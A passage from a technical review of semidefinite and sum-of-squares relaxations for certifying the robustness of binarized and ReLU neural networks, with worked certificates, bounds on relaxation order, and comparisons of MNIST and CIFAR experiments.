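Lasserre proved that the bounds converge to the true minimum as the order grows, provided the constraints bound the variables in a suitable algebraic sense. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues add, citing a theorem by Jiawang Nie, that convergence is "generically finite", meaning that some finite order is exact for all but exceptional choices of the coefficients. BNN weights are not generic, since they are all 1, −1 or 0, so this theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a finite order is exact for a given network. A direct argument does guarantee this, and it also gives an upper limit on the order needed.

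Suppose the inputs range over a box, as they do under a max-norm limit, and let N be the total number of hidden neurons. A pattern a assigns a value aᵢ of +1 or −1 to each hidden neuron. Its indicator polynomial is

Iₐ = (1 + a₁h₁)/2 · (1 + a₂h₂)/2 · … · (1 + a_N h_N)/2.

It equals 1 if the hidden outputs match the pattern and 0 if any of them differs. Replacing each hᵢ² by 1 gives three useful facts:

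- Iₐ² = Iₐ, so the indicator is itself a square.
- hᵢIₐ = aᵢIₐ, so multiplying by the indicator lets us substitute the pattern's values for the hidden outputs.
- The indicators of all 2ᴺ patterns add up to 1.

Let f(a) be the margin for pattern a and let m be the true minimum. The margin depends only on the hidden outputs, so f − m is the sum over all patterns of (f(a) − m)Iₐ². If f(a) is at least m, the term is a nonnegative number times a square, which a certificate may contain. If f(a) is below m, its coefficient is negative, but no permitted input can produce that pattern because m is the minimum. The remaining step is to write −Iₐ² as a certificate for every impossible pattern.

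A pattern a can be impossible because the outputs it assigns to one layer determine the pre-activation of a neuron i in the next layer, and aᵢ may have the opposite sign. The product of aᵢ and the pre-activation is then a negative number −δ. Multiplying this neuron's constraint hᵢzᵢ by Iₐ² gives −δIₐ², and dividing by δ gives the certificate −Iₐ².

Otherwise, no input in the box gives the first-layer pre-activations the signs that the pattern requires. The sign requirements aᵢzᵢ ≥ 0 and the limits of the box are all linear inequalities in the inputs. Since they have no common solution, Farkas's lemma gives nonnegative multipliers for which the weighted left-hand sides add up to −1. Multiplying this identity by Iₐ² and replacing aᵢIₐ² with hᵢIₐ² turns the left side into a sum of squares times constraints and the right side into −Iₐ².

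The squared indicator has degree 2N and a constraint has degree at most 2, so no term exceeds degree 2N + 2. The relaxation of order N + 1 is therefore exact. Writing the box with quadratic constraints doesn't change this. If u is the change in a coordinate, then

ε − u = [(ε − u)² + (ε² − u²)]/(2ε),

which expresses the linear limit as a square plus the quadratic constraint. A Euclidean ball gives the same order. If the ball contains no input for a pattern, a plane separates it from the inputs that would produce the pattern, and a similar identity of degree two proves that the ball lies on its side of the plane.

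The small network with real inputs and a limit of ε = 1/2 shows the construction at work. Every input lies between 1/2 and 3/2, and the smallest margin is 1. The difference f − 1 is 2 when both hidden outputs are +1, 0 when they differ, and −2 when both are −1. Only the last pattern needs a proof that it is impossible. Let

P = (1 + h₁)(1 + h₂)/4 and Q = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)/4

be the indicators of the patterns with two outputs of +1 and two outputs of −1. Then

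f − 1 = 2P² + (4/3)Q² · [h₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½)].

If both outputs are +1, then P = 1 and Q = 0, and both sides equal 2. If the outputs differ, then P = Q = 0, and both sides equal 0. If both are −1, the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ cancels inside the bracket and leaves −3/2, so both sides equal −2. Every term in the bracket is a constraint, so the identity proves f ≥ 1. Its highest-degree term has degree six, which corresponds to order 3, or N + 1 with N = 2 hidden neurons.

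This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If the inputs are restricted to ±1, the set of inputs is no longer a box, so the same argument has to include them in the pattern. For the small network, which has five ±1 variables, this guarantees that the relaxation is exact by order 6.

### Fewer cases need a lower order

The construction treats all 2ᴺ patterns separately, like a verifier that tries every combination of hidden outputs. Shorter proofs give certificates of lower order. The linear inequalities of integer programming provide a useful building block, because Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues show that each of them has a certificate of order two. For the first neuron of the small network, with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and ±1 inputs, it is

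1 + h₁ − (2/3)s = (1 − h₁)²/6 · (h₁s) + (1 + h₁)²/12 · [(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)²].

Substituting h₁² = 1 and xᵢ² = 1 turns the first term on the right into (h₁ − 1)s/3 and the second into (1 + h₁)(3 − s)/3, which add up to the left side. The identity proves h₁ ≥ (2/3)s − 1, which is the lower bound from the unrounded big-M form. Second-order SDP bounds are therefore never worse than those of that LP relaxation.

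We can combine these certificates with indicators to turn a branch-and-bound proof into a single certificate. If the proof uses the same inequalities and fixes at most k hidden neurons in each subproblem, we multiply the linear proof for each subproblem by the squared indicator of its fixed outputs and add the results. The squared indicators have degree at most 2k and the building blocks have degree 4, so the sum is a certificate of order at most k + 2. A network that needs little branching therefore has a low-order certificate even if it has many neurons. The order may still be high in the worst case, because the proof may have to branch on nearly every neuron.

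For the small network with one flip, second order is enough. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ as before, and let d = (1 − h₁)/2. Then

f − 1 = 2d²(h₁s) + 2d²(s − 1) + (1 + h₂)²/2.

To check the identity, use h₁² = 1 and h₂² = 1:

1. The square d² equals (1 − 2h₁ + 1)/4, which is d again.
2. The product dh₁ equals (h₁ − 1)/2, which is −d. The first term is therefore −2ds.
3. The second term is 2ds − 2d. Adding the first leaves −2d, which is h₁ − 1.
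4. The last term is (1 + 2h₂ + 1)/2, which is 1 + h₂.

The total is h₁ + h₂, and this is f − 1.

Each term is nonnegative when the adversary makes at most one flip, because the first contains the constraint h₁s ≥ 0, the second contains the flip limit s ≥ 1, and the third is a square. So f is at least 1. The highest degree is four, which corresponds to a relaxation of order 2.

The certificate follows the proof by stable neurons in the first section. The polynomial d is the indicator of h₁ = −1. If h₁ were −1, its constraint would require −s ≥ 0, but the flip limit requires s − 1 ≥ 0, and adding the two gives the contradiction −1 ≥ 0. The last term accounts for the worst value of h₂, so the proof doesn't need the constraint on the second neuron. It doesn't use xᵢ² = 1 either, so it holds for all real inputs whose sum is at least 1.

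With two flips the identity still holds, but it no longer proves anything. At (−1, −1, 1), s is −1 and both hidden outputs are −1. The three terms are 2, −4 and 0, which sum to −2, and f is −1. The second term is negative because this input violates s ≥ 1.

A solver finds such identities numerically, so the coefficients of the two sides differ slightly. If every variable lies between −1 and +1, the two sides differ at any point by at most the sum of the absolute coefficient errors. Subtracting this sum from λ restores a valid bound. Small negative eigenvalues of G need a similar correction. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues propose bounding all these errors with interval arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed range for each number.

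### Published limits on the order

*Sum-of-squares hierarchies for binary polynomial optimization* (Laurent and Slot, 2020) summarizes the main results on the order needed for exactness when the only constraints are that n variables equal ±1, or equivalently 0 or 1. Lasserre and Monique Laurent showed that order n is always enough. A later theorem lowers this to about half of n for polynomials of low degree. Fawzi, Saunderson and Parrilo (2015), in *Sparse sum-of-squares certificates on finite abelian groups*, proved the bound of about half of n for quadratic polynomials without linear terms, as Laurent had conjectured.

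| Polynomial to minimize | Order that is always enough | Order for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| any polynomial | n | 100 |
| degree d | (n + d − 1)/2, rounded up | 52 if d = 4 |
| quadratic without linear terms | n/2, rounded up | 50 |

Part of the proof by Fawzi and colleagues uses the fact that multiplying a polynomial by a product of ±1 variables doesn't change its square. For example, x₁x₂x₃ − x₁ has degree three, but multiplying it by x₁ gives x₂x₃ − 1, which has degree two and the same square. Well-chosen multipliers bring every polynomial in the certificate down to about half the maximum degree.

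The limit for quadratics can't be lowered in general, because Laurent found problems that need order n/2. The polynomial q above is the case n = 3, where order 1 fails and order 2 is exact. Allowing more than two values per variable changes the limit little. *Exact algorithms for quadratic optimization over roots of unity* (2025) proves that order ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 is enough for quadratic problems whose variables are restricted to equally spaced points on a circle.

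These theorems don't apply directly to a BNN, because its neurons impose inequalities. If the inputs are ±1, one can remove the inequalities by writing each hidden output as a polynomial in the inputs. For the small network, this gives

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

h₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/2,

and so f = x₁ + x₂ + 1. If the adversary may choose any ±1 input, the theorems now apply with n equal to the number of inputs. But a neuron with hundreds of inputs generally needs a polynomial with exponentially many terms, and a limit on the number of flips brings back an inequality.

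With inequalities, the order may have to be close to n. *On the Hardest Problem Formulations for the 0/1 Lasserre Hierarchy* (2015) characterizes the problems in which the relaxation can still miss the minimum at order n − 1, including some with a linear objective and linear constraints. It cites an earlier example, a knapsack problem, whose constraint compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a neuron does. This doesn't prove that any particular BNN needs such a high order. But unless P = NP, no fixed order can be exact for all BNNs, because relaxations of fixed order take only polynomial time to solve, leaving aside technical questions of numerical precision.

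Even at order n/2, the relaxation is too large to solve. With 100 variables restricted to ±1, the matrix has 101 rows at first order, 5,051 at second order and 166,751 at third order. At order 50 it has about 7 × 10²⁹. The networks that Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues tested have 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, or 1,784 variables. At second order, a single matrix would have about 1.6 million rows and take roughly 20 terabytes in double precision. Reaching the guaranteed order N + 1 for such a network, which has 1,000 hidden neurons, would require a matrix with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

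Stopping earlier gives a bound with a known worst-case error, but only at orders that are still too high. Laurent and Slot consider orders r that are a fixed fraction t of n, with t at most 1/2. For large n, they show that the gap between the bound and the minimum, divided by the largest absolute value of the polynomial, is at most a constant times

½ − √(t(1 − t)).

This expression is 0.2 at t = 0.1, 0.07 at t = 0.25 and 0 at t = 0.5. The constant depends on the degree. For quadratics, the theorem starts to apply at about t = 0.22, which is order 220 for 1,000 variables. It also assumes that there are no inequality constraints.

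### Splitting the first relaxation by layers

In practice, solvers for large networks therefore use the first-order relaxation. Because the network is layered, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues can replace the relaxation's single large matrix with many smaller ones, each covering a group of related variables. They call the original relaxation dense and the split one sparse, and the two give the same bound at first order.

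This is because a first-order certificate multiplies variables only in pairs, and the product of two different variables corresponds to one entry of the symmetric matrix G and its mirror image. The neuron constraints multiply a neuron's output only by the outputs of the previous layer. If no constraint multiplies two variables together, as with two inputs, the corresponding entry of G must be zero, because otherwise their product would appear on only one side of the identity.

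Matrices with suitable patterns of zeros split into smaller ones without losing anything. In the polynomial

a² − 2ab + 2b² − 2bc + c² = (a − b)² + (b − c)²,

for instance, a and c never occur in the same product, and the polynomial splits into one square for the group {a, b} and one for {b, c}. To state the general condition, draw a graph that connects two variables whenever they belong to a common group. The graph must be chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut between two variables that aren't neighbours on the cycle. A theorem in matrix theory then guarantees that any matrix with this pattern and no negative eigenvalue is a sum of smaller matrices of the same kind, one per group.

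The connections of a BNN aren't chordal, because two neurons in one layer and two in the next form a cycle of four with no connection across it. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues add the missing connections by keeping whole layers together. With two hidden layers, each group consists of the entire first hidden layer and either one input or one neuron of the second hidden layer. The network with 1,784 variables has 1,284 such groups of 501 variables each, so the largest matrix shrinks from 1,785 rows to 502. The groups overlap heavily, and the time saved depends on the network. The small network has three groups, {h₁, h₂, x₁}, {h₁, h₂, x₂} and {h₁, h₂, x₃}.

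A finer split can weaken the bound. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues mention one that puts each pair of neurons from adjacent layers in its own group. It is usually faster but gives much coarser bounds. They state that these pairs satisfy the ordering condition they require of groups, under which each group's overlap with all earlier ones lies inside a single earlier group. But in a cycle of four, the last pair shares one neuron with one earlier pair and its other neuron with another, so the condition fails. The expression

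a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂

shows how much this can matter. Its minimum over ±1 values is −2. The dense first-order bound is −2√2, or about −2.83. With a separate group for each of the four pairs, every product can reach its own worst value, and the bound falls to −4.

The equality between sparse and dense bounds also doesn't extend to higher orders. At second order, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ can come from x₁x₂ times x₃x₄ or from x₁x₃ times x₂x₄, so entries of the matrix can be nonzero and cancel each other. The sparse bounds still converge to the true minimum if the groups satisfy the ordering condition and the problem explicitly limits the size of the variables. But the argument for order N + 1 uses indicators that multiply neurons from all layers, so it applies only to the dense hierarchy.

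Equality at first order means only that the split adds no error. The first-order bound can still be weaker than an LP bound unless the encoding includes extra constraints.

### ReLU networks

The ReLU activation function also has an exact polynomial encoding. If v is the pre-activation and x the output, then x = max(0, v) is equivalent to

x ≥ 0, x ≥ v and x(x − v) = 0.

The equation requires x to be 0 or v, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. At v = 0 both options give x = 0, so the encoding holds there too. However, the argument for finite exactness doesn't apply to ReLU neurons. Although each neuron is either active or inactive, its output varies continuously, so an indicator built from factors such as (1 + h)/2 can't identify the active ones.

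Researchers have instead looked for conditions under which a low order is exact. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied DeepSDP, an SDP method for ReLU networks that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. An SDP relaxation of a quadratic problem is exact if and only if it has an optimal solution of rank one. Azuma and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a solution exists for a network with a single neuron and for networks with one hidden layer whose inputs lie in an ellipsoid or a box. For the box, their result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so each neuron has its own input.

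Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, allow some sharing. They first remove every neuron whose pre-activation keeps the same sign over the whole box, and then connect two remaining neurons if they have an input in common. A sparse relaxation of order two is exact if the following conditions hold, together with a condition on the quantity to be bounded:

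- Each remaining neuron shares inputs with at most one other.
- The shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Each neuron's private inputs can make its pre-activation positive or negative whatever the values of the shared inputs.

Replacing the sign activations of the small network with ReLU shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose each input can vary by up to ε around 1. For ε between 1/3 and 1, only the second neuron's pre-activation can change sign, so there is no sharing to consider. For ε above 1, both pre-activations can change sign. The two neurons share all three inputs, so neither has a private input, and their weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) aren't proportional, so the theorem doesn't apply. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron shares its inputs with all the others.

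A stronger condition on the matrix can make the ReLU relaxation exact for every feed-forward network, but it makes the problem intractable again. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a reformulation by Brown and colleagues that splits each pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, so that all variables are nonnegative. The reformulation requires the matrix of their products to be completely positive, meaning that it has the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Minimizing over such matrices gives the true minimum, but even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

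The doubly nonnegative relaxation replaces this condition with two simpler ones: the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Its bound lies between the standard SDP bound and the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 small ReLU networks and report that it matched the exact integer-programming result in 95% of instances. To save time, their solver writes the matrix as a product of two thin factors, which turns a convex problem into one with local minima. The value at a local minimum can exceed the relaxation's true minimum and is not a valid bound by itself, so their method also searches for a certificate that the solution is globally optimal.

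Computation time limits the use of SDP relaxations for both binarized and ReLU networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that SDP relaxations of ReLU networks are typically tighter than most other convex relaxations, but that existing solvers take roughly cubic time and don't scale to medium-sized models.

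## How good are the polynomial relaxations that can be solved in practice?

The first-order relaxation is usually the only practical one for large networks, but its plain form can give a worse bound than an LP that takes much less computation. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tighten it by adding constraints that every run of the network satisfies. On two MNIST networks, the tightened relaxation proved robustness for many more images than the LP did. A mixed-integer solver proved robustness for even more images at every max-norm limit tested, but the tightened relaxation did better at the largest Euclidean limits.

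### Why the plain bound can be worse than an LP

For a neuron with output h and pre-activation r = w·x + b, where all n weights are ±1, the polynomial encoding requires h·r ≥ 0. The first-order relaxation requires only that the average of h·r be nonnegative, which can hold even when some of the averaged values are negative.

Suppose every input always agrees with its weight. Then r is always n + b, which is positive if |b| is less than n, so the neuron should output +1. If a fair coin decides h instead, h·r is n + b half the time and −(n + b) the other half. The average is 0, so the relaxation accepts it. The moment matrix is:

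| | 1 | x | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | wᵀ | 0 |
| x | w | wwᵀ | 0 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix above has no negative eigenvalue because its entries are the moments of an actual distribution, although the network cannot produce that distribution. The LP relaxation does better here because its lower bound, h ≥ 2r/(n + b) − 1, forces h = 1 when r = n + b. If the objective is h minus this lower bound, the LP's minimum is at least 0, while the matrix gives −1.

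Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues use this matrix to argue that every BNN with at least two hidden layers has some linear objective for which the plain first-order bound is below the LP bound. Their proof specifies the averages only for one neuron in the last hidden layer and its inputs, and earlier layers can make these averages impossible. For example, if two earlier neurons compute sign(x + ½) and sign(x − ½), even the relaxation can't fix the first at −1 and the second at +1. The weakness they describe does exist, but their proof doesn't cover every network.

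It occurs in the small network with at most one flip. The relaxation allows the following averages:

- Each input averages 1/3, and the three inputs always agree with one another.
- Each hidden output averages −2√2/3, or about −0.94, and the two outputs always agree.
- Every product of an input and an output averages 0.

The three inputs then add up to 1 on average, as the flip limit requires, and both neuron constraints hold with an average of exactly 0. No distribution over ±1 values has these averages, but their moment matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The average margin is about −0.89, so the plain first-order bound can't be higher than that, whereas the LP bound is −1/3.

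### Four products that repair the bound

The repair begins by splitting h·r ≥ 0 into two constraints:

(h + 1)r ≥ 0 and (h − 1)r ≥ 0.

In a real run, one of the two left-hand sides is always zero and the other is 2h·r. Half their sum is h·r, so the new pair implies the old constraint. The pair also rules out the coin flip, because (h − 1)r would average −(n + b).

Splitting alone is not enough. For a neuron with zero bias, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues give another matrix that satisfies both constraints and lowers the same objective to 1 − √2, or about −0.41. They therefore add two more products, which they call tautologies:

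(h + 1)(n − w·x) ≥ 0 and (1 − h)(n + w·x) ≥ 0.

These inequalities hold for every run of the network because w·x always lies between −n and n, so none of the factors can be negative. They limit the averages of the products of h with the inputs, which the relaxation otherwise constrains too loosely.

The LP's lower bound on h now follows from an identity:

h + 1 − 2r/(n + b) = [(h − 1)r + (h + 1)(n − w·x)]/(n + b).

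On the right-hand side, the products of h with the inputs cancel, which leaves the linear expression on the left. A similar identity gives the LP's upper bound:

1 − h + 2r/(n − b) = [(h + 1)r + (1 − h)(n + w·x)]/(n − b).

Both right-hand sides combine the new constraints with positive coefficients, and no term has a degree above two. The first-order relaxation therefore implies every inequality of the LP, so its bound is never worse than the LP's for linear objectives. Without the extra products, the certificates for these inequalities needed order two. If some weights are zero, n counts only the nonzero ones. For the first layer, the inputs must lie between −1 and +1, which rescaling can ensure.

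The improvement can be large. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues computed all three bounds for 11 randomly generated networks with no zero weights and two to five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The LP and plain SDP bounds lay between −75 and −84, and the LP bound was better in 8 cases. The repaired bounds lay between −16 and −33. Each took 7 to 37 minutes to compute, about as long as the plain SDP bounds. The gain was smaller for networks with very few connections. With 2,000 inputs, two layers of 1,000 neurons and two nonzero weights per neuron, the repaired bound was −945, compared with −990 for the plain SDP and −1,000 for the LP.

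### Using the limit on the adversary

In the small network with one flip, the four products improve the bound only to −1/3, the same as the LP. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. For the first hidden neuron, one of the tautologies is (1 − h₁)(3 + s) ≥ 0, which relies on the fact that s is never below −3. With at most one flip, s is never below 1, so we can use a stronger product:

(1 − h₁)(s − 1) ≥ 0.

Adding the constraint (h₁ − 1)s ≥ 0 gives

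(1 − h₁)(s − 1) + (h₁ − 1)s = h₁ − 1 ≥ 0.

Since h₁ can't exceed 1, it must equal 1. The relaxation also proves 1 + h₂ ≥ 0, using the same square as the previous section's certificate. Adding the two results gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0, so f ≥ 1, which is the exact minimum. The earlier certificate had order two, but first order is enough here because no product has degree above two.

The same step works for any neuron whose pre-activation r has a known lower bound l. Multiplying 1 − h by r − l and adding (h − 1)r gives l(h − 1) ≥ 0, which proves h = 1 whenever l is positive. Under a max-norm limit, rescaling each input's permitted range to run from −1 to +1 builds the limit into the first layer's tautologies. Later layers need bounds from another method, such as Kim and Luedtke's layer-by-layer tests.

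Verifiers for ReLU networks also multiply pairs of valid inequalities, a method known as the reformulation-linearization technique. There are usually too many products to include them all. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), Boyer, Rambour and colleagues ran an earlier method with 10% of the products and their own with 60% or 100%, depending on the network.

### Tests on MNIST

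Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues trained two networks with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs. In one network 34% of the weights were zero, and in the other 19%. Both classified more than 95% of test images correctly. The verification experiments used the first 100 test images and ran on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. Mosek solved the SDPs, and Gurobi solved the mixed-integer problems with a limit of 600 seconds each. Gurobi only had to find an input with a margin of zero or less or prove that none exists, not find the exact minimum margin.

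The table shows how many images each method certified as robust under a max-norm limit, measured in brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. The last column counts images for which the mixed-integer solver found an error, which an SDP bound can't do.

| Zero weights | Limit | LP | SDP | Mixed-integer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3 |
| 34% | 0.50 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 4 |
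| 34% | 1.00 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 15 |
| 34% | 1.50 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 3 |
| 19% | 0.50 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 9 |
| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 |

In every row, the SDP certified more images than the LP, and the mixed-integer solver certified more than the SDP. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues describe their method as 15.75% and 25.67% "less conservative" than the LP on the two networks. These figures are the average differences, in percentage points, between the SDP and LP columns.

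They also compared the bounds themselves on the first network. For each image, they took the lowest margin among 10,000 random inputs from the perturbation set as an estimate of the true minimum. On average, the SDP closed 21% of the gap between the LP bound and this estimate at the smallest limit, and 53% at the largest. Random sampling rarely finds the worst input, so the SDP probably closed a larger share of the gap to the true minimum.

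All these limits are very small, and in five of the seven rows the limit is below one brightness level, so the adversary could not change an ordinary 8-bit image at all. The results apply to networks that accept continuous inputs, and some of the errors found may not correspond to any image that a standard file can store. Kim and Luedtke used inputs that lay on a grid and verified changes of about eight levels per pixel on average, but their network was smaller.

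The SDP compares better under a Euclidean limit. In the limits below, two units correspond to one brightness level, so a limit of 30 allows one pixel to change by 15 levels or 225 pixels to change by one level each.

| Zero weights | Limit | SDP | Mixed-integer | Errors found | Average SDP time (s) | Average mixed-integer time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10 | 70 | 93 | 3 | 5 | 33 |
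| 34% | 20 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 20 | 447 |
| 34% | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 556 |
| 19% | 5 | 81 | 96 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 19% | 10 | 46 | 58 | 3 | 19 | 273 |
| 19% | 15 | 27 | 23 | 4 | 63 | 476 |

The SDP certified more images than the mixed-integer solver at the two largest limits for the first network and at the largest for the second. At the largest limits, the SDP certified 17 images that the mixed-integer solver could not settle in time, and the mixed-integer solver certified 6 that the SDP could not.

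### Which images the speedups cover

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues report average speedups of 4.5 for max-norm limits and 11.4 for Euclidean limits. The times they list for the images that the SDP certified at each network's largest limit reproduce both numbers:

| Limit | Zero weights | Images | Average SDP time (s) | Average mixed-integer time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm, 1.50 | 34% | 6 | 27 | 192 |
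| Max-norm, 0.75 | 19% | 9 | 52 | 187 |
| Euclidean, 30 | 34% | 13 | 18 | 467 |
| Euclidean, 15 | 19% | 27 | 37 | 294 |

Over the two max-norm rows, the mixed-integer solver takes about 2,831 seconds in total and the SDP about 630, a ratio of 4.5. These totals are the sums of each row's average time multiplied by its number of images. The ratio for the Euclidean rows is 11.4.

This selection favours the SDP because it leaves out every image the SDP failed to certify. At the same two max-norm limits, the mixed-integer solver certified 19 other images and found errors in 30. But a run that reached the time limit counts as only 600 seconds, which understates the SDP's advantage on those images.

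How the two solvers compare also depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. At the smallest max-norm limit on the first network, the mixed-integer solver averaged 0.04 seconds on the images that the SDP certified, while the SDP averaged 3.58. The comparison varies even more between individual images. With a Euclidean limit of 20, the SDP took 10 seconds on one image and the mixed-integer solver took 0.07. With a limit of 30, the SDP took 10 seconds on another image, and the mixed-integer solver had no answer after 600 seconds.

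The integer program in these tests is also weaker than the strongest available, because it lacks the two-variable inequalities that Kim and Luedtke published the following year. Those inequalities greatly reduced branching in Kim and Luedtke's experiments. Neither paper compares the SDP bound with their method.

### A larger network

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues also tested a network for CIFAR-10 with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons. It classified 47.66% of test images correctly, including 22 of the 40 they selected for verification. The max-norm limit was at most a fifth of a brightness level, and each method had an hour per image.

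The SDP certified 4 of the 22 images, taking between 6 and 20 minutes each. The mixed-integer solver certified one of these in 9 seconds and reached the time limit on the other three. The mixed-integer solver also found errors for 12 images that the SDP could not settle, usually in under two seconds. Running both methods would have settled 16 of the 22 images, compared with 13 for the mixed-integer solver alone.

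### Rounding errors

Rounding can flip the sign of a first-layer pre-activation when the inputs are continuous. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues give the example of a computed value of −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, which doesn't reliably show that the output is −1. A wrong sign can make an impossible run look possible, or the reverse, and so change the solver's verdict. They therefore give the mixed-integer solver a margin of 10⁻⁷ when it determines a sign.

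A margin makes the solver more stable but doesn't by itself provide a proof. If the margin excludes pre-activations close to zero, the solver may miss an error, as in the SMT example with δ = 0.01. If it allows both +1 and −1 as outputs for those pre-activations, the solver may report an error that the network never makes.

An SDP bound is easier to correct because it depends on a single algebraic identity. As the previous section described, interval arithmetic can bound the numerical error in that identity, and subtracting this error from the SDP bound makes it rigorous. For the MNIST networks, the sparse relaxation has up to 1,284 matrices with 502 rows each. If the smallest eigenvalue of every matrix were −10⁻⁸ instead of zero, adding 10⁻⁸ to each diagonal entry would remove the negative eigenvalues. Because no squared variable exceeds 1, this would lower the bound by at most 1,284 × 502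 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.006. The smallest positive bound that Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues list is 0.14, so it would stay positive after this correction. They describe the correction as easy, but the bounds they list are uncorrected solver values.

A corrected bound applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The polynomial encoding allows both outputs when a pre-activation is exactly zero, but only one when it is −10⁻¹⁷. A device that rounds such a sum up to zero could therefore behave differently from the verified network.

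### The limits of SDP solvers

Each step of Mosek's interior-point method takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the matrix size. Splitting the matrix by layers helps, but one of the smaller matrices still covers the whole first hidden layer and at least one other variable, so a layer of 5,000 neurons would need a matrix with at least 5,002 rows. The CIFAR-10 problems were probably manageable because the formulation leaves out neurons whose values are fixed across the perturbation set, and such a small perturbation limit fixes many of them.

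Depth can also cause problems for interior-point methods, which are reliable only if some permitted matrix has strictly positive eigenvalues. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that this condition tends to fail in deep ReLU networks. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer and computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a permitted matrix could be. On MNIST, this maximum averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers, 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and zero, apart from numerical error, with ten. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, their solver finished 98% of the problems with two to eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen.

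Ueda and colleagues tried five ways of restoring the condition, which together solved 88% of the problems on which existing methods had failed. They also found that explicit bounds on each neuron's output, which earlier work had routinely added, made the failure more likely. Redundant constraints can therefore make an SDP tighter but harder to solve. BNNs may be less affected, because their relaxation lacks x(x − v) = 0, one of the constraints that Ueda and colleagues found the condition was most sensitive to. The experiments by Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues don't show whether they are, because the networks tested had at most five hidden layers.

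To reduce computation for ReLU networks, Boyer and colleagues combine all rival classes into one SDP, as Kim and Luedtke do for integer programs. On a CIFAR-100 network with 100 classes, their method averaged 2,091 seconds per image and certified 121 of the 139 images that the network classified correctly. The earlier method with 10% of the products took 92,776 seconds on the one image they tried. Results were mixed on MNIST, which has ten classes. On one network, their method certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for two earlier methods. On another, it certified 25 of 96, compared with 41, and took longer.

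The method saves time by removing stable neurons. A ReLU neuron that is always active still passes on a varying value, so removing it creates products between distant layers, which the method has to bound separately. A stable BNN neuron is a constant, so removing it would not weaken the relaxation.

The factored method of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, avoids the large matrix in the main computation. On artificial networks of growing size, the time to solve the factored problem grew roughly linearly, while the interior-point solver ran out of memory at 11 layers of 11 neurons. However, the method also needs a certificate of global optimality, which they currently search for by solving another SDP as large as the original. They leave a faster search to future work.

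*SDP-CROWN* gives up some accuracy to handle much larger networks. It builds on bound propagation, which bounds each activation function above and below by linear functions and passes these through the network. When perturbations are limited to Euclidean norm ρ, the usual method encloses the permitted n-dimensional ball in a box whose corners are at distance √n ρ from its centre. *SDP-CROWN* uses an SDP to derive a linear bound for the ball, adding only one parameter per layer. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1 around zero, the usual lower bound is −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. *SDP-CROWN* replaces the 1 with 1/√2, the smallest number for which the bound holds.

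On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, *SDP-CROWN* certified 63.5% of 200 images, at an average of 73 seconds per image. Ordinary bound propagation certified 2.5%, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. On a small MNIST network, *SDP-CROWN* certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while a full SDP certified 53% in about 18 minutes per image. *SDP-CROWN*'s formula applies to ReLU, so a BNN would need a new derivation for the sign activation.

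### SDP bounds inside branch and bound

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues suggest using their bound in place of the LP bound in branch-and-bound solvers such as Gurobi. A tighter bound lets the solver discard subproblems earlier, and the combined method would still be exact. On one MNIST image with a max-norm limit of 1.5, the SDP proved in 71 seconds that the image's margin was at least 11.18, while the mixed-integer solver found no answer in 600 seconds.

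The SDP bound takes much longer to compute than the LP bound. At that limit, the SDP took an average of 38 seconds and the LP 0.06 seconds, so a solver could compute more than 600 LP bounds in the time of one SDP bound. The SDP is worth using only if each one replaces hundreds of LP subproblems. It would be most useful for large perturbations, where the LP bound is so weak that the solver has to branch many times.

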